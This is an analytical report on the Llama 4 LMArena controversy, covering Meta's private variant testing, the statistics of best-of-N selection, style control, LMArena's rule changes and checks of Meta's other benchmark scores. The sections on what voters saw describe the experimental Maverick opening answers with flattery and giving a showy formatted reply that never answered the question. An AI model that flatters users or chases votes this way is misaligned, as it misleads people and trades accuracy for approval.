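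"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. A smaller crawl of LMArena's vision leaderboard, which ranks models on questions about images, found 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

The method is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. A variant called kronus identified itself as Llama 73 times, which is hard to dismiss, but two others are on the list because of a single reply each, and 14 private models never gave a usable answer. A model can also name the wrong company. LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, usually identified themselves as ChatGPT. Another developer's model built on Llama could have been counted as Meta's in the same way. The evidence is weakest for seven variants called unicorn-engine, which gave 18 identifying replies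 between them. Without those, Meta would still have 20 variants on the main leaderboard, twice as many as Google.

LMArena did not list the count of 27 among the audit's errors. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, it confirmed that "we helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4" and said it had done the same for many others. The count is therefore an estimate, but Meta's extensive private testing is not in dispute.

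The dates of Meta's tests are less certain than some summaries suggest. Singh and colleagues write in places that Meta tested all 27 variants in March, but their records show two of them, frost and anonymous-engine-2, in battles on 17 and 27 February. The crawl also coincided with the run-up to Llama 4, and the researchers accept that they may have undercounted variants from companies with fewer launches in those months. The comparison of 27 variants with 10 is therefore weak evidence of which company tested more over a year.

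Singh and colleagues had only circumstantial evidence of earlier testing. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a second Google model took first place on the 21st. They thought this unlikely unless Google had been testing several versions at once. Their guess is reasonable, and if it is right, Meta was using an established practice.

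The audit could not establish how Meta chose among its variants. The researchers never saw the private scores and did not identify which codename, if any, belonged to the experimental Maverick. In the abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta, writing instead that "one provider" tested 27 variants before making one public in second place. Even this wording favors Meta, because the second-place model's score was public but the model itself was not.

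### Whether private testing was a secret privilege

Singh and colleagues called the testing of many variants an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. That policy did disclose that unreleased models could be tested, but not that a company could test many variants.

The 2024 policy described private testing. LMSYS wrote in it that only the company would receive an unreleased model's result, so readers could infer that some results would never be published. But the policy neither mentioned nor prohibited one company testing a large batch of variants at the same time and picking the best. In its reply, LMArena came close to conceding this omission when it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every company could test multiple variants.

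The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. LMArena said that private testing was open to all and that large laboratories submitted more variants because they built more models. The crawl partly supports this, since it found one private model each from smaller companies such as Reka and StepFun. Singh and colleagues report no case of LMArena refusing anyone private testing.

They do report that Cohere, which had entered models since March 2024, learned about multi-variant testing only in November, when it asked the organizers why its own model appeared so seldom. Even if the practice was open to everyone, providers who did not know about it could not use it. Lack of awareness may explain why academic laboratories were absent, but they also have fewer models to test. The evidence shows that providers had unequal knowledge of the practice and used it very unequally, but it does not show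 that LMArena reserved it for favoured providers.

Eight of the audit's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, and The Decoder noted that rules favouring larger American companies might hurt Cohere in particular. The researchers disclosed this interest, and also that the study grew out of their own frustration as entrants and that Cohere had submitted private variants as an experiment. Their interest is a reason to check their interpretations, but it matters less for the counts, since they published the codenames and sample replies and invited companies to correct them.

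LMArena also has financial interests. In 2024 it relied on donated money, cloud computing and model access, which it said came without conditions. Since September 2025 it has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on its latest funding round. The company presents itself as a neutral third party, but its customers now include the kind of company it ranks. It began selling evaluations after the Llama 4 dispute, so those sales cannot explain how it behaved in April 2025.

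### What companies gain from users' prompts

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives all the prompts visitors send to the model and can keep them. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to rely on what LMArena shares, which under the policy at the time was up to 20% of the battles involving its model, with the votes.

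Singh and colleagues estimated each company's access from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%. Another 41 models that met a stricter definition of open source had 8.9%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the true share was 40.9%. Much of the disagreement is over which models count as open. If Llama and other open-weight models are included, Singh and colleagues' figures add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. OpenAI and Google have the same large shares under either definition.

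Companies that tested more variants received more prompts. Cohere found that its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often, whichever company had made them, to give visitors a better experience. But it also gave priority to new models. Under weights that it published in May 2025, a new model counted five times as heavily in the draw as an ordinary one until it had 3,000 votes, so a company with a steady supply of new variants could keep benefiting. In small samples from single days, the Google and Meta models that appeared most often were both unreleased variants. Google's enigma was in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January, and Meta's gaia was in 27 of 151 on 19 March.

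The prompts are useful to developers partly because many of them recur. Cohere's servers received 197,217 single-message conversations from LMArena between November 2024 and April 2025, and on average about a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer that has one month's prompts already has some of the next month's. LMArena removes many copies of the most common prompts before it calculates scores, which makes the advantage from exact repeats smaller than one would expect from these figures, but knowing what kinds of things visitors ask would still help.

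To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues took a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters and trained three copies that differed only in the share of training examples from LMArena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from LMArena, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

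| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit's much-quoted "112%" is the relative gain in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this result could not support a claim about LMArena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. The researchers justified using ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and LMArena's.

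LMArena is right that nobody should read 112% as a gain on the leaderboard. The two measures correlate across ordinary models, but they may not agree for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The objection does not change the main finding that, with everything else equal, training on LMArena data made a model much better at answering LMArena's kind of question, at least according to an AI judge.

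The researchers also took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to LMArena. One multiple-choice test is weak evidence for that, because the model might have become better at open-ended conversation generally, which MMLU would hardly measure. The experiment also doesn't show that Meta trained Llama 4 on prompts from its private tests. Singh and colleagues thought companies probably used such data, but they inferred this from the incentive to rank highly.

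### How the rules changed

LMArena promised on 7 April 2025 to update its policies. In the next version, dated 27 May, LMArena (2025) stated for the first time that all companies could test multiple variants before release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models from June and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. The list addressed a complaint in the audit, which had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's code marked only 47 as retired.

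The May rules placed only weak limits on private testing. LMArena would mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes from after the model's release, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel. A company could avoid the mark by testing no more than ten at a time. Companies still did not have to release the version they had tested. The rules required a service to stay unchanged while it was on the leaderboard only if a third party had built it on someone else's model.

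LMArena dropped the threshold of ten on 18 September 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, every model tested anonymously would from then on carry a "preliminary" tag after its release until it had received enough new votes. This addresses luck in the private test, because the score of a variant that won by chance should fall as new people vote on it. There is a separate dispute over how many points such selection adds.

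Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rules dated 30 April 2026, requires written confirmation that a tested model is identical to the one its maker will release. This is the requirement most directly relevant to the Maverick affair. A company that wants a public score before general release must also publicly announce that access will follow within two weeks of the score. If the tested and released models differ, LMArena removes the model until it can test it again. The score is preliminary in the meantime.

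If these rules had been in force a year earlier, Meta could not honestly have listed the experimental Maverick. The 2024 rule should also have excluded it, but it left LMArena solely responsible for noticing the violation. A company would now have to make a false written statement to list such a model. The penalty is still fairly mild, since removal would come after the launch-day headlines, and the rules do not explain how LMArena would detect a mismatch. The changelog records no removal for a mismatch, although LMArena logs retirements elsewhere.

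### Where the identity rule does not apply

The written confirmation applies only to this early-release route. A company can instead test a model anonymously, release a model publicly, and have its score listed in the ordinary way. The rules treat the tested and released models as the same, but do not require the company to confirm that they are. The released model gets only the preliminary tag.

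Fresh votes on the public version would probably reveal a large difference from the private one eventually. But in the first days after a launch, when a company is most likely to advertise its score, that score could still rest mainly on votes on the private version. The rules don't specify how many fresh votes are enough.

The April 2026 text also let a company choose the system prompt under which LMArena tested its public model. A model can behave quite differently under different system prompts, so the tested version could have the same weights as the one customers used and still sound unlike it. By October 2026, Arena's rules no longer offered that choice, and they restricted the leaderboard to models available worldwide from their original makers. The written confirmation still applied only to early releases.

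### What the audit asked for

Singh and colleagues made five demands, and LMArena has met them unevenly.

| Demand in the audit | LMArena's rules of 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant, permanently | Companies receive the scores of unreleased variants privately |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time per company | No cap except the site's capacity |
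| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion | No quotas |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Mostly uniform selection, with extra battles for new and leading public models |
| List every retired model | A public list |

LMArena has in practice rejected the first two, which would do the most to end best-of-N selection. It has some reason to be wary, since visitors enjoy trying unreleased models and companies might stop offering them if every failed experiment became public. Singh and colleagues accepted that private testing has legitimate uses. Their proposal would keep models anonymous before release but still let readers see how many attempts lay behind a high score. The preliminary tag, by contrast, looks the same whether a company tested one variant or thirty.

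The rules on data have changed little. LMArena still gives companies conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80% of battles. LMArena reweights the votes so that frequent appearances do not distort the scores, but reweighting does not limit how many prompts a company collects. In May 2025, LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but the 2026 text commits it only to releasing a fraction of its data.

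LMArena went further than its critics had asked in addressing the mismatch between listed and publicly released models. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that nothing guaranteed the two would match, but none of their five demands would have required it. A company limited to three variants, with all three scores published, could still have advertised the best one and released a different one.

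## What raised the experimental version's score

LMArena's voters gave the experimental Maverick a score of 1417, which put it second. When the site tested the released Maverick, that version scored 1273, with a margin of +10/−12, and came 32nd. For a gap of 144 points, the formula behind the scores gives

P(experimental beats released) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70

so the experimental version should win about 70 of every 100 votes between the two. On a crowded leaderboard, that was worth 30 places. The models above the released Maverick included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Tech Edition noted that most of these had been around for some time.

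The experimental version's 1417 is from the launch on 5 April, and the released version's result is from about 11 April. LMArena recalculates every score as votes arrive, so the difference between the two is slightly imprecise, though a week of voting is unlikely to move an established score by more than a few points. Faulty hosting might also have lost the released version some early votes, but it was no higher at the end of the month, when Patel put it 35th.

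Luck may account for part of the gap, if Meta tested many versions and advertised the one that happened to score best. The versions may also have differed in quality, so that testing helped Meta find a good one. Or Meta may have trained the experimental version to suit the tastes of the people who vote. If the cause was luck, the score was too high. In the other two cases, it accurately reflected how voters responded to that model, and the question is how much weight to give their approval.

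### How much luck can add

The typical size of the random error in an Arena score is its standard error, written σ below. Suppose a company enters N identical copies of a model whose true score is μ. Each copy gets a score of μ plus a random error, and the company publishes only the highest. On average, the published score is

E[highest of N] = μ + c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. With one copy c is zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It rises slowly because very lucky draws are rare, and going from 27 copies to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error.

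In an appendix to their audit, Singh and colleagues calculate that the standard error (σ) for a model facing opponents of equal strength is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, σ is 6.3 points. At the time, LMArena required 2,000 votes to list a model it had tested before release, which gives a σ of 7.8. The released Maverick's margin of +10/−12, read as a 95% interval, implies a σ of about 5.6. A σ of 10 would mean only 1,200 votes, fewer than the site required, so 10 is a generous upper limit here.

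| Identical copies tested | Luck if σ = 5.6 | Luck if σ = 7.8 | Luck if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 11 points | 16 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 13 points | 17 points | 22 points |

If Meta had picked the luckiest of 27 equally good versions, it would have gained between 11 and 20 points, at most about a seventh of the 144-point gap. Even with the largest standard error in the table, a score 144 points too high would be more than 14 standard errors above the true value, and Meta could not have made enough attempts to get that by luck.

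Even 11 to 20 points may be an overestimate, because nobody outside Meta has shown that the experimental Maverick was one of the 27 private variants in the audit, or that Meta chose it for its score. If Meta chose that version before seeing any votes, luck was as likely to lower its score as to raise it.

New votes gradually dilute this kind of luck, as LMArena points out, but the old votes stay in the calculation. A model that entered the leaderboard with 2,000 votes and 16 lucky points would have all 16 on launch day, when companies advertise their scores. It would have about 8 left after 2,000 more votes and about 3 after 8,000 more.

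### Why the two sides' estimates differ

Public estimates of how much private testing raises a score differed mostly because each side allowed different things to vary. LMArena put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and accused the audit of claiming more than 100.

| Estimate | Variants | Real differences between variants? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena's simulation | 50 | no | about 11 points |
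| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | no | 17.7 points |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | yes, standard deviation of 20 points | about 56 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | yes | about 50 points |
| Singh and colleagues, summary box | 10 | yes | about 100 points |

For identical models, the two sides nearly agree. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points because they approximate c(N) with the square root of 2 ln N, a common formula that is too high when N is this small. For 50 copies, it gives 2.80 instead of the exact 2.25. With the exact value, their calculation gives about 14 points, only 3 more than LMArena found.

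The larger figures come from models that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200, increased the number tested to as many as 50, and recorded the highest score found. In the May 2025 version of their paper, a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 for 20. These figures cannot both describe the same family, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 requires only about 27. The 100 is probably left over from an earlier draft, since LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputes a claim of 100 points for 20 variants. The main text and the appendix both give the lower figure, so it is safer to quote.

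LMArena objected in the note that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model and merely drew numbers from a bell curve. The May text describes simulated battles and scores fitted with Bradley–Terry, so the researchers may have changed their method in response. LMArena's other objection applies to either method: the size of the gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, and Singh and colleagues chose that number without measuring it on LMArena. LMArena started its own simulation from real votes, but it entered the same model 50 times, which is not what companies do. Neither side's figure estimates how much Meta gained.

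The note's most important complaint is that the audit mixes the luck of the vote with real differences between models. LMArena regards only the luck as a bias, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". A calculation using the audit's example supports the distinction. The example has 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each tested with 3,000 votes. With the exact c(N), the winner's published score should be about 47 points above the family's average. Luck adds a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so real differences cause 400/440 of the variance in the scores (20² out of 20² + 6.3²). They account for the same share of the winner's lead, or about 43 points, and luck accounts for the other 4 or so. Luck's share would be smaller if the variants differed more.

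Singh and colleagues say that this "selection bias" never vanishes, however many votes come in. But the effect they describe isn't an error in the score, because if voters prefer the chosen variant, its high score is correct.

The concern about fairness still holds after this correction. In another simulation, a company with the weaker family of models tests several variants and publishes the best, while a company with the stronger family submits just one, and the weaker family's model ranks higher. That ranking of the two published models may well be right. But readers often treat a leaderboard as a ranking of companies, and in this case it would partly reflect how many attempts each company had made.

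Choosing among ordinary variants would not have raised Maverick's score by 144 points. To gain that much over a typical variant by picking the best of 27, Meta would have needed variants whose scores had a standard deviation of about 72 points. If the released Maverick resembled the weakest of the 27 instead of a typical one, a standard deviation of about 36 points would have been enough. Both figures are much larger than the 20 points in the audit's example. A company could get such a wide spread by deliberately training some variants to behave very differently from others, but then most of the gain would come from the training rather than the selection.

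### Two tests with real votes

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on LMArena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles text and images, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. They stopped at two to avoid wasting volunteers' time. One copy scored 1069 (+19/−23) and the other 1052 (+21/−22), and four other models ranked between them.

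LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. It also complained that the audit had left the margins out, although the May version includes them. LMArena was right about the statistics, because with margins that wide, the scores of two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more roughly a quarter of the time.

The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 (+29/−25) and 1059 (+18/−23), with nine models in between. These margins also overlap slightly, but that does not prove the versions are equal. Chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. Singh and colleagues describe the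 two scores as the extremes of those they obtained, which is a reason not to treat 38 points as typical.

This pair comes closest to measuring how much a company gains by choosing between finished candidate models. The score gap between the two Maverick versions was nearly four times as large as the gap between this pair.

### What the voters saw

That leaves tuning as the most likely main cause, and the direct evidence supports this. LMArena put the published battles in a public viewer on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The experimental Maverick's long answers were also heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the benchmark. According to Digital Watch, people who tried the released version noticed that it lacked this expressive style.

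Readers who browsed the battles were often baffled by which answers had won. A commenter on Mowshowitz's Substack, thezvi, advised anyone who wanted to do well on LMArena to start by praising the user, and said it was hard to find a Maverick answer that didn't open with a compliment such as "That's a very insightful question!" This is one irritated reader's impression rather than a count, but it describes a habit that measuring length and formatting would not reveal.

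The audit contains another clue, which it does not discuss. Most of Meta's private variants identified themselves in a few words, but one codenamed spider began a reply with "Very direct and refreshing!" It gave its name and maker, added "That's it", and then continued for a long paragraph comparing Meta's staff to teachers and mentors. The exchange shows that Meta was testing at least one extremely chatty model on the site in the months before the launch, alongside others that were quite terse, but it doesn't show that spider was the experimental Maverick.

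LMArena's statement, which Willison reproduced, and Zuckerberg's later remark both suggest that Meta tuned the experimental version deliberately, but neither explains how. Meta reported using reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization for Maverick in general, and either would work if Meta used it to favour livelier answers. Singh and colleagues add that a company can benefit from LMArena's data without training on it directly. It can use the data to decide how much weight to give each type of training example, or to write artificial examples that resemble visitors' questions.

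### What style control removes

If the experimental Maverick had won votes only because its answers were long and heavily formatted, correcting for length and formatting should have brought it down close to the released version. Style control makes this correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it to explain two puzzles on the leaderboard, the high rank of OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and the low rank of Anthropic's Claude, which many people found better in use. With the style term included, the Bradley–Terry equation becomes

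P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + w·s)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and s is the difference in style between their answers, such as how much longer A's answer is and how many more headings, lists and bold phrases it has. The weights w come from the votes and measure how much each feature helps an answer win when the models' strengths are held fixed.

With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points, The Decoder reported. That score can't be compared with its earlier 1417 because the two are calculated differently, but the ranks can be compared. By rank, length and formatting explain a small part of the experimental version's advantage, since fifth place is still far above the released version's 32nd. A proper comparison would need both versions' ranks with style control on.

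In an April 2025 post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues tested whether tone and emoji explained more of the score. They counted the emoji in each answer and had a Google model classify its tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. When they added both to the equation, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

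| Feature of an answer | Weight in the equation |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Length has by far the largest weight, about eight times that of headings. Emoji, which dominated the jokes about Maverick, have a tiny negative effect once length, formatting and tone are accounted for. They may have been the most visible feature of answers that won because they were long and warm.

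Tone appears to matter more in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as a gap of about 100 points would predict. But these percentages compare answers that also differ in length and come from different models. When Chen and colleagues dropped the length and formatting terms from their equation, the weight of a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, which suggests that some of its apparent appeal comes from cheerful answers also being longer. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask to be insulted for fun.

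These results do not show how much Meta's tuning contributed. The weights are averages over all the models on the site, so they could miss the effect of humour or praise in a model that uses them unusually well. The five tone categories cannot distinguish sincere encouragement from flattery. A company can also train a model to handle the kinds of request that LMArena's visitors make, and the resulting advantage would count as strength in the equation because it is unrelated to length or layout.

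Style control can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains a step that the shorter one left out, and a numbered list may be the clearest way to give instructions. The equation treats both cases like padding and reduces the credit for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better. The experimental Maverick's fifth place therefore doesn't show its rank on substance alone, and its manner may have helped it more than that place suggests.

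### Whether pleasing voters is a merit

LMArena holds that any substantial rise in a model's score must come from a real improvement in the model. The arithmetic above partly supports this, since at least 120 of the 144 points reflect a real difference in how people responded to the two Mavericks. Whether that difference is an improvement depends on what the votes measure.

There is a serious case for accepting the voters' preferences, since they judged blind and on their own questions. If most of them preferred the experimental Maverick, it seems presumptuous for a critic reading the transcripts afterwards to say they were wrong. The Decoder reported LMArena's argument that if testing helps companies optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This seems right for light conversation, where the aim is to enjoy the exchange.

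The opposing argument is that people often vote for answers they haven't checked. Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data, claims that LMArena's users will choose an impressive-looking answer over a correct one even when the impressive one is made up. Its example is the tuned Maverick's reply when asked the time, which listed several bulleted options with bold text and emoji but didn't answer the question. One example is weak evidence, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in persuading developers that free public votes are a poor guide.

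The better general evidence favours the voters, because Chiang and colleagues found that a sample of votes agreed well with experts' judgments. But they published that finding in 2024, a year before the experimental Maverick appeared. Voters and experts can agree about most models and still disagree about one trained to please voters. Singh and colleagues cite Charles Goodhart's warning that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it as a target, which could easily happen with a model tuned for votes.

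The votes also come from LMArena's visitors, whom Singh and colleagues describe as leaning towards developers and fond of puzzles and test questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". One published sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, only a few pages of text, so its votes don't measure how well a model handles long documents, which was one of Llama 4's main selling points.

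Voters also judge only a single conversation. An assistant that calls a question insightful may please a first-time user, but someone who uses it for work will read the same compliment dozens of times a day and have to scroll past it to reach the answer. The experimental Maverick's score is good evidence that new users liked talking to it briefly. That is a fairly small part of what matters to a developer choosing a model to build into a product. A test on the developer's own tasks would have been more useful than either Arena score.

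## Whether the other benchmark results were sound

Most of the results in Meta's model card come from tests with right and wrong answers, where compliments and emoji don't raise the score. These results have drawn two accusations. In April 2025 an anonymous post alleged that Meta had mixed test questions into Llama 4's training. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different tests. A company could do either without the other, though headlines tend to call both "benchmark manipulation". Outsiders can check for a switched model far more easily than for leaked test questions.

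### The anonymous post

The post appeared in Chinese on 1point3acres, a forum for Chinese speakers in North America, and spread more widely through Reddit. Its author claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI organisation. In the translation that VentureBeat quoted, the author wrote that Llama 4 had done badly in internal testing and that company leaders "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks during the post-training process" to reach a presentable result. The author also claimed to have resigned over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 technical report.

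VentureBeat called the post unverified, and FastML acknowledged that it might be bait. The post contains little that an outsider could check. At the launch, Meta published a blog post and model cards but nothing like the long paper that accompanied Llama 3, as AI News pointed out in *Llama 4's Controversial Weekend Release* (2025). Outsiders therefore had no author list to check for a missing name.

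The post made one checkable claim, that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. The vice-president, Joelle Pineau, had announced on 1 April that she was leaving, and Marcus took this as support for the rumour. But Pineau ran FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group, which is separate from the organisation that built Llama 4. She wrote that she was leaving with "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers, and she promoted the Llama 4 release that weekend. Her departure was already public when the post appeared, so anyone could have included it. In the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the author says only that they had "heard" about her motive. FastML's version omits that qualification, which makes the claim sound firmer than it was.

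The main charge is also loosely worded. The author wrote that leaders *suggested* mixing test sets into training, then called the practice unacceptable, which implies that the team went ahead. It is unclear from the translations which tests were meant or whether the released models came out of that training.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, answered on 7 April that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". Licheng Yu, a research manager at Meta, also replied, according to DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies*. Yu, who led the reinforcement-learning stage for text and images in both released models, denied that the team had overfitted to test sets, meaning trained so closely on particular questions that the score overstates the model's ability. AI News summarises what is probably the same comment, and reports that the person at Meta also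 asked the accuser for evidence.

Yu's denial has some value as evidence because he ran part of post-training, the stage the accusation concerned. But it comes from a weak source, a translated digest that also wrongly lists Llama 4 as having twenty trillion parameters. Both men also had obvious reasons to defend their own work. Still, they denied the charge under their own names, while the only insider known to have made it did so anonymously and without documents. On that evidence alone, there is little reason to believe the accusation.

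Neither denial covers accidental training on test questions. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets, which most naturally means that nobody did so on purpose. Even if that is true, Maverick's 22 trillion tokens of training data could contain test questions that somebody had posted on a website.

### What LeCun said

LeCun spoke on the record to Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models ...". He was accusing the team of switching models, which does not support the anonymous post's allegation about training on the answers, because a team that switches models has no need to do that.

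His seniority gives the remark weight, but he was not close to the work. The Decoder reported that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He may have heard about the benchmarks from colleagues or inferred what happened from the public dispute. He was also leaving to start a company based on the view that large language models are a dead end, so he was not a neutral witness to Llama 4's failure, though he may still be right.

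Read narrowly, LeCun's phrase "different models for different benchmarks" describes only what had been public since the week of the launch. Meta used the experimental Maverick for LMArena and, as far as anyone knows, the released Maverick for everything in the model card. Read broadly, the phrase means that the team kept several tuned versions and reported whichever did best on each test. The plural "benchmarks" somewhat favours the broad reading, but LeCun names no test in the quoted remarks. The Decoder's account of the interview includes no reply from Meta.

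### Running Meta's tests again

Because Llama 4's weights are open, outsiders can check whether Meta used a special version to get its other benchmark scores. If it did, people who ran the same tests on the downloadable model would get lower scores, as happened on LMArena.

Meta reported that the released Maverick scored 80.5 on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; 69.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions; and 43.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, checked some of Meta's figures to make sure that their software ran the models correctly. The vLLM developers tested Maverick on three kinds of chip, and their tests included ChartQA, a set of questions about charts.

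| Test | Model | Meta's figure | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Maverick | 80.5 | 80.2 to 80.4 | 80.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Scout | 74.3 | not given | 75.2 |
| ChartQA | Maverick | 90.0 | 89.3 to 89.4 | not given |

These are close matches, and SGLang's figure for Scout is higher than Meta's. The vLLM check is not fully independent, since vLLM's developers thanked a long list of Meta staff for "extensive accuracy evaluation". But SGLang published instructions for repeating its run, so anyone with the hardware could expose a false figure.

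No one has mentioned the testing company Artificial Analysis having such help. Even Mowshowitz, who thought very badly of the release, accepted in *llama does not look good 4 anything* that Artificial Analysis had confirmed Meta's scores, though "only on the benchmarks Meta chose". Epoch AI's index combines many tests, so it can't confirm any one figure.

The broad reading of LeCun's remark therefore looks wrong for the tests that outsiders repeated, because the downloadable model gets the scores Meta published. Among the results nobody repeated, the largest group is for Behemoth. According to Neowin, Meta claimed that Behemoth was better than GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on science and mathematics tests. Meta never released the model, so outsiders could not check those figures. If LeCun knew of a switch other than the one on LMArena, it could have been in the Behemoth results or the less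 popular image tests, but nothing he is quoted as saying suggests either.

A matching score from an outside tester is not evidence for or against contamination, because a model that has memorised a test's answers will reproduce them whoever runs the test.

### Faulty hosting as an explanation

Many early users found the models much worse than Meta's figures suggested. Al-Dahle blamed faults at the services hosting them, saying Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready". Some of the faults were real. Digits, an accounting-software company, attributed the poor benchmark results to the outside programs that served Llama 4, and listed fixes by the developers of one of them, vLLM. One fix was to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and vLLM's code had wrongly shared one step, a rescaling of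 numbers, across all the heads. Such an error could make answers worse without causing an obvious failure.

Digits looked at Scout, which also gained seven points when Artificial Analysis corrected its scoring, while Maverick gained one. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". This was a fault in the scoring, not the hosting, but it shows that a tester in the first week could badly underrate Scout for reasons unrelated to its ability. FastML had called Scout's original score "abysmal" and later added a note about the correction.

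Hosting faults explain much less of Maverick's poor results. When vLLM's developers announced that their program could run the model, they got within a few tenths of a point of Meta's MMLU-Pro score, so at least one correct way of running Maverick existed almost from the start. A particular service may still have had a broken copy, which would have given its testers bad results. But such faults should have cleared within days, as Al-Dahle expected, and no comparable recovery in Maverick's scores followed.

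### Tests Meta did not choose

A company chooses which tests to advertise, so it can report honest scores and still give a flattering picture by leaving out the tests on which its model does badly. The results below come from tests that were not in Meta's model card. Mowshowitz collected several of them in the week of the launch, and the rest come from VentureBeat, AI News and The Decoder.

| Test | What it involves | Maverick | For comparison |
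|---|---|---|---|
| Aider polyglot | 225 coding tasks | 16% | about level with Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B |
| BigCodeBench | coding tasks | 41st of 192 models | Scout was 97th |
| LiveBench | a mixture of regularly replaced questions | 54.38 | just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| ARC-AGI-1 | abstract visual puzzles | 4.38% | Scout scored 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | harder puzzles of the same kind | 0% | Scout also scored 0% |
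| Fiction.live, 120,000 tokens | questions about long stories | 28.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% |

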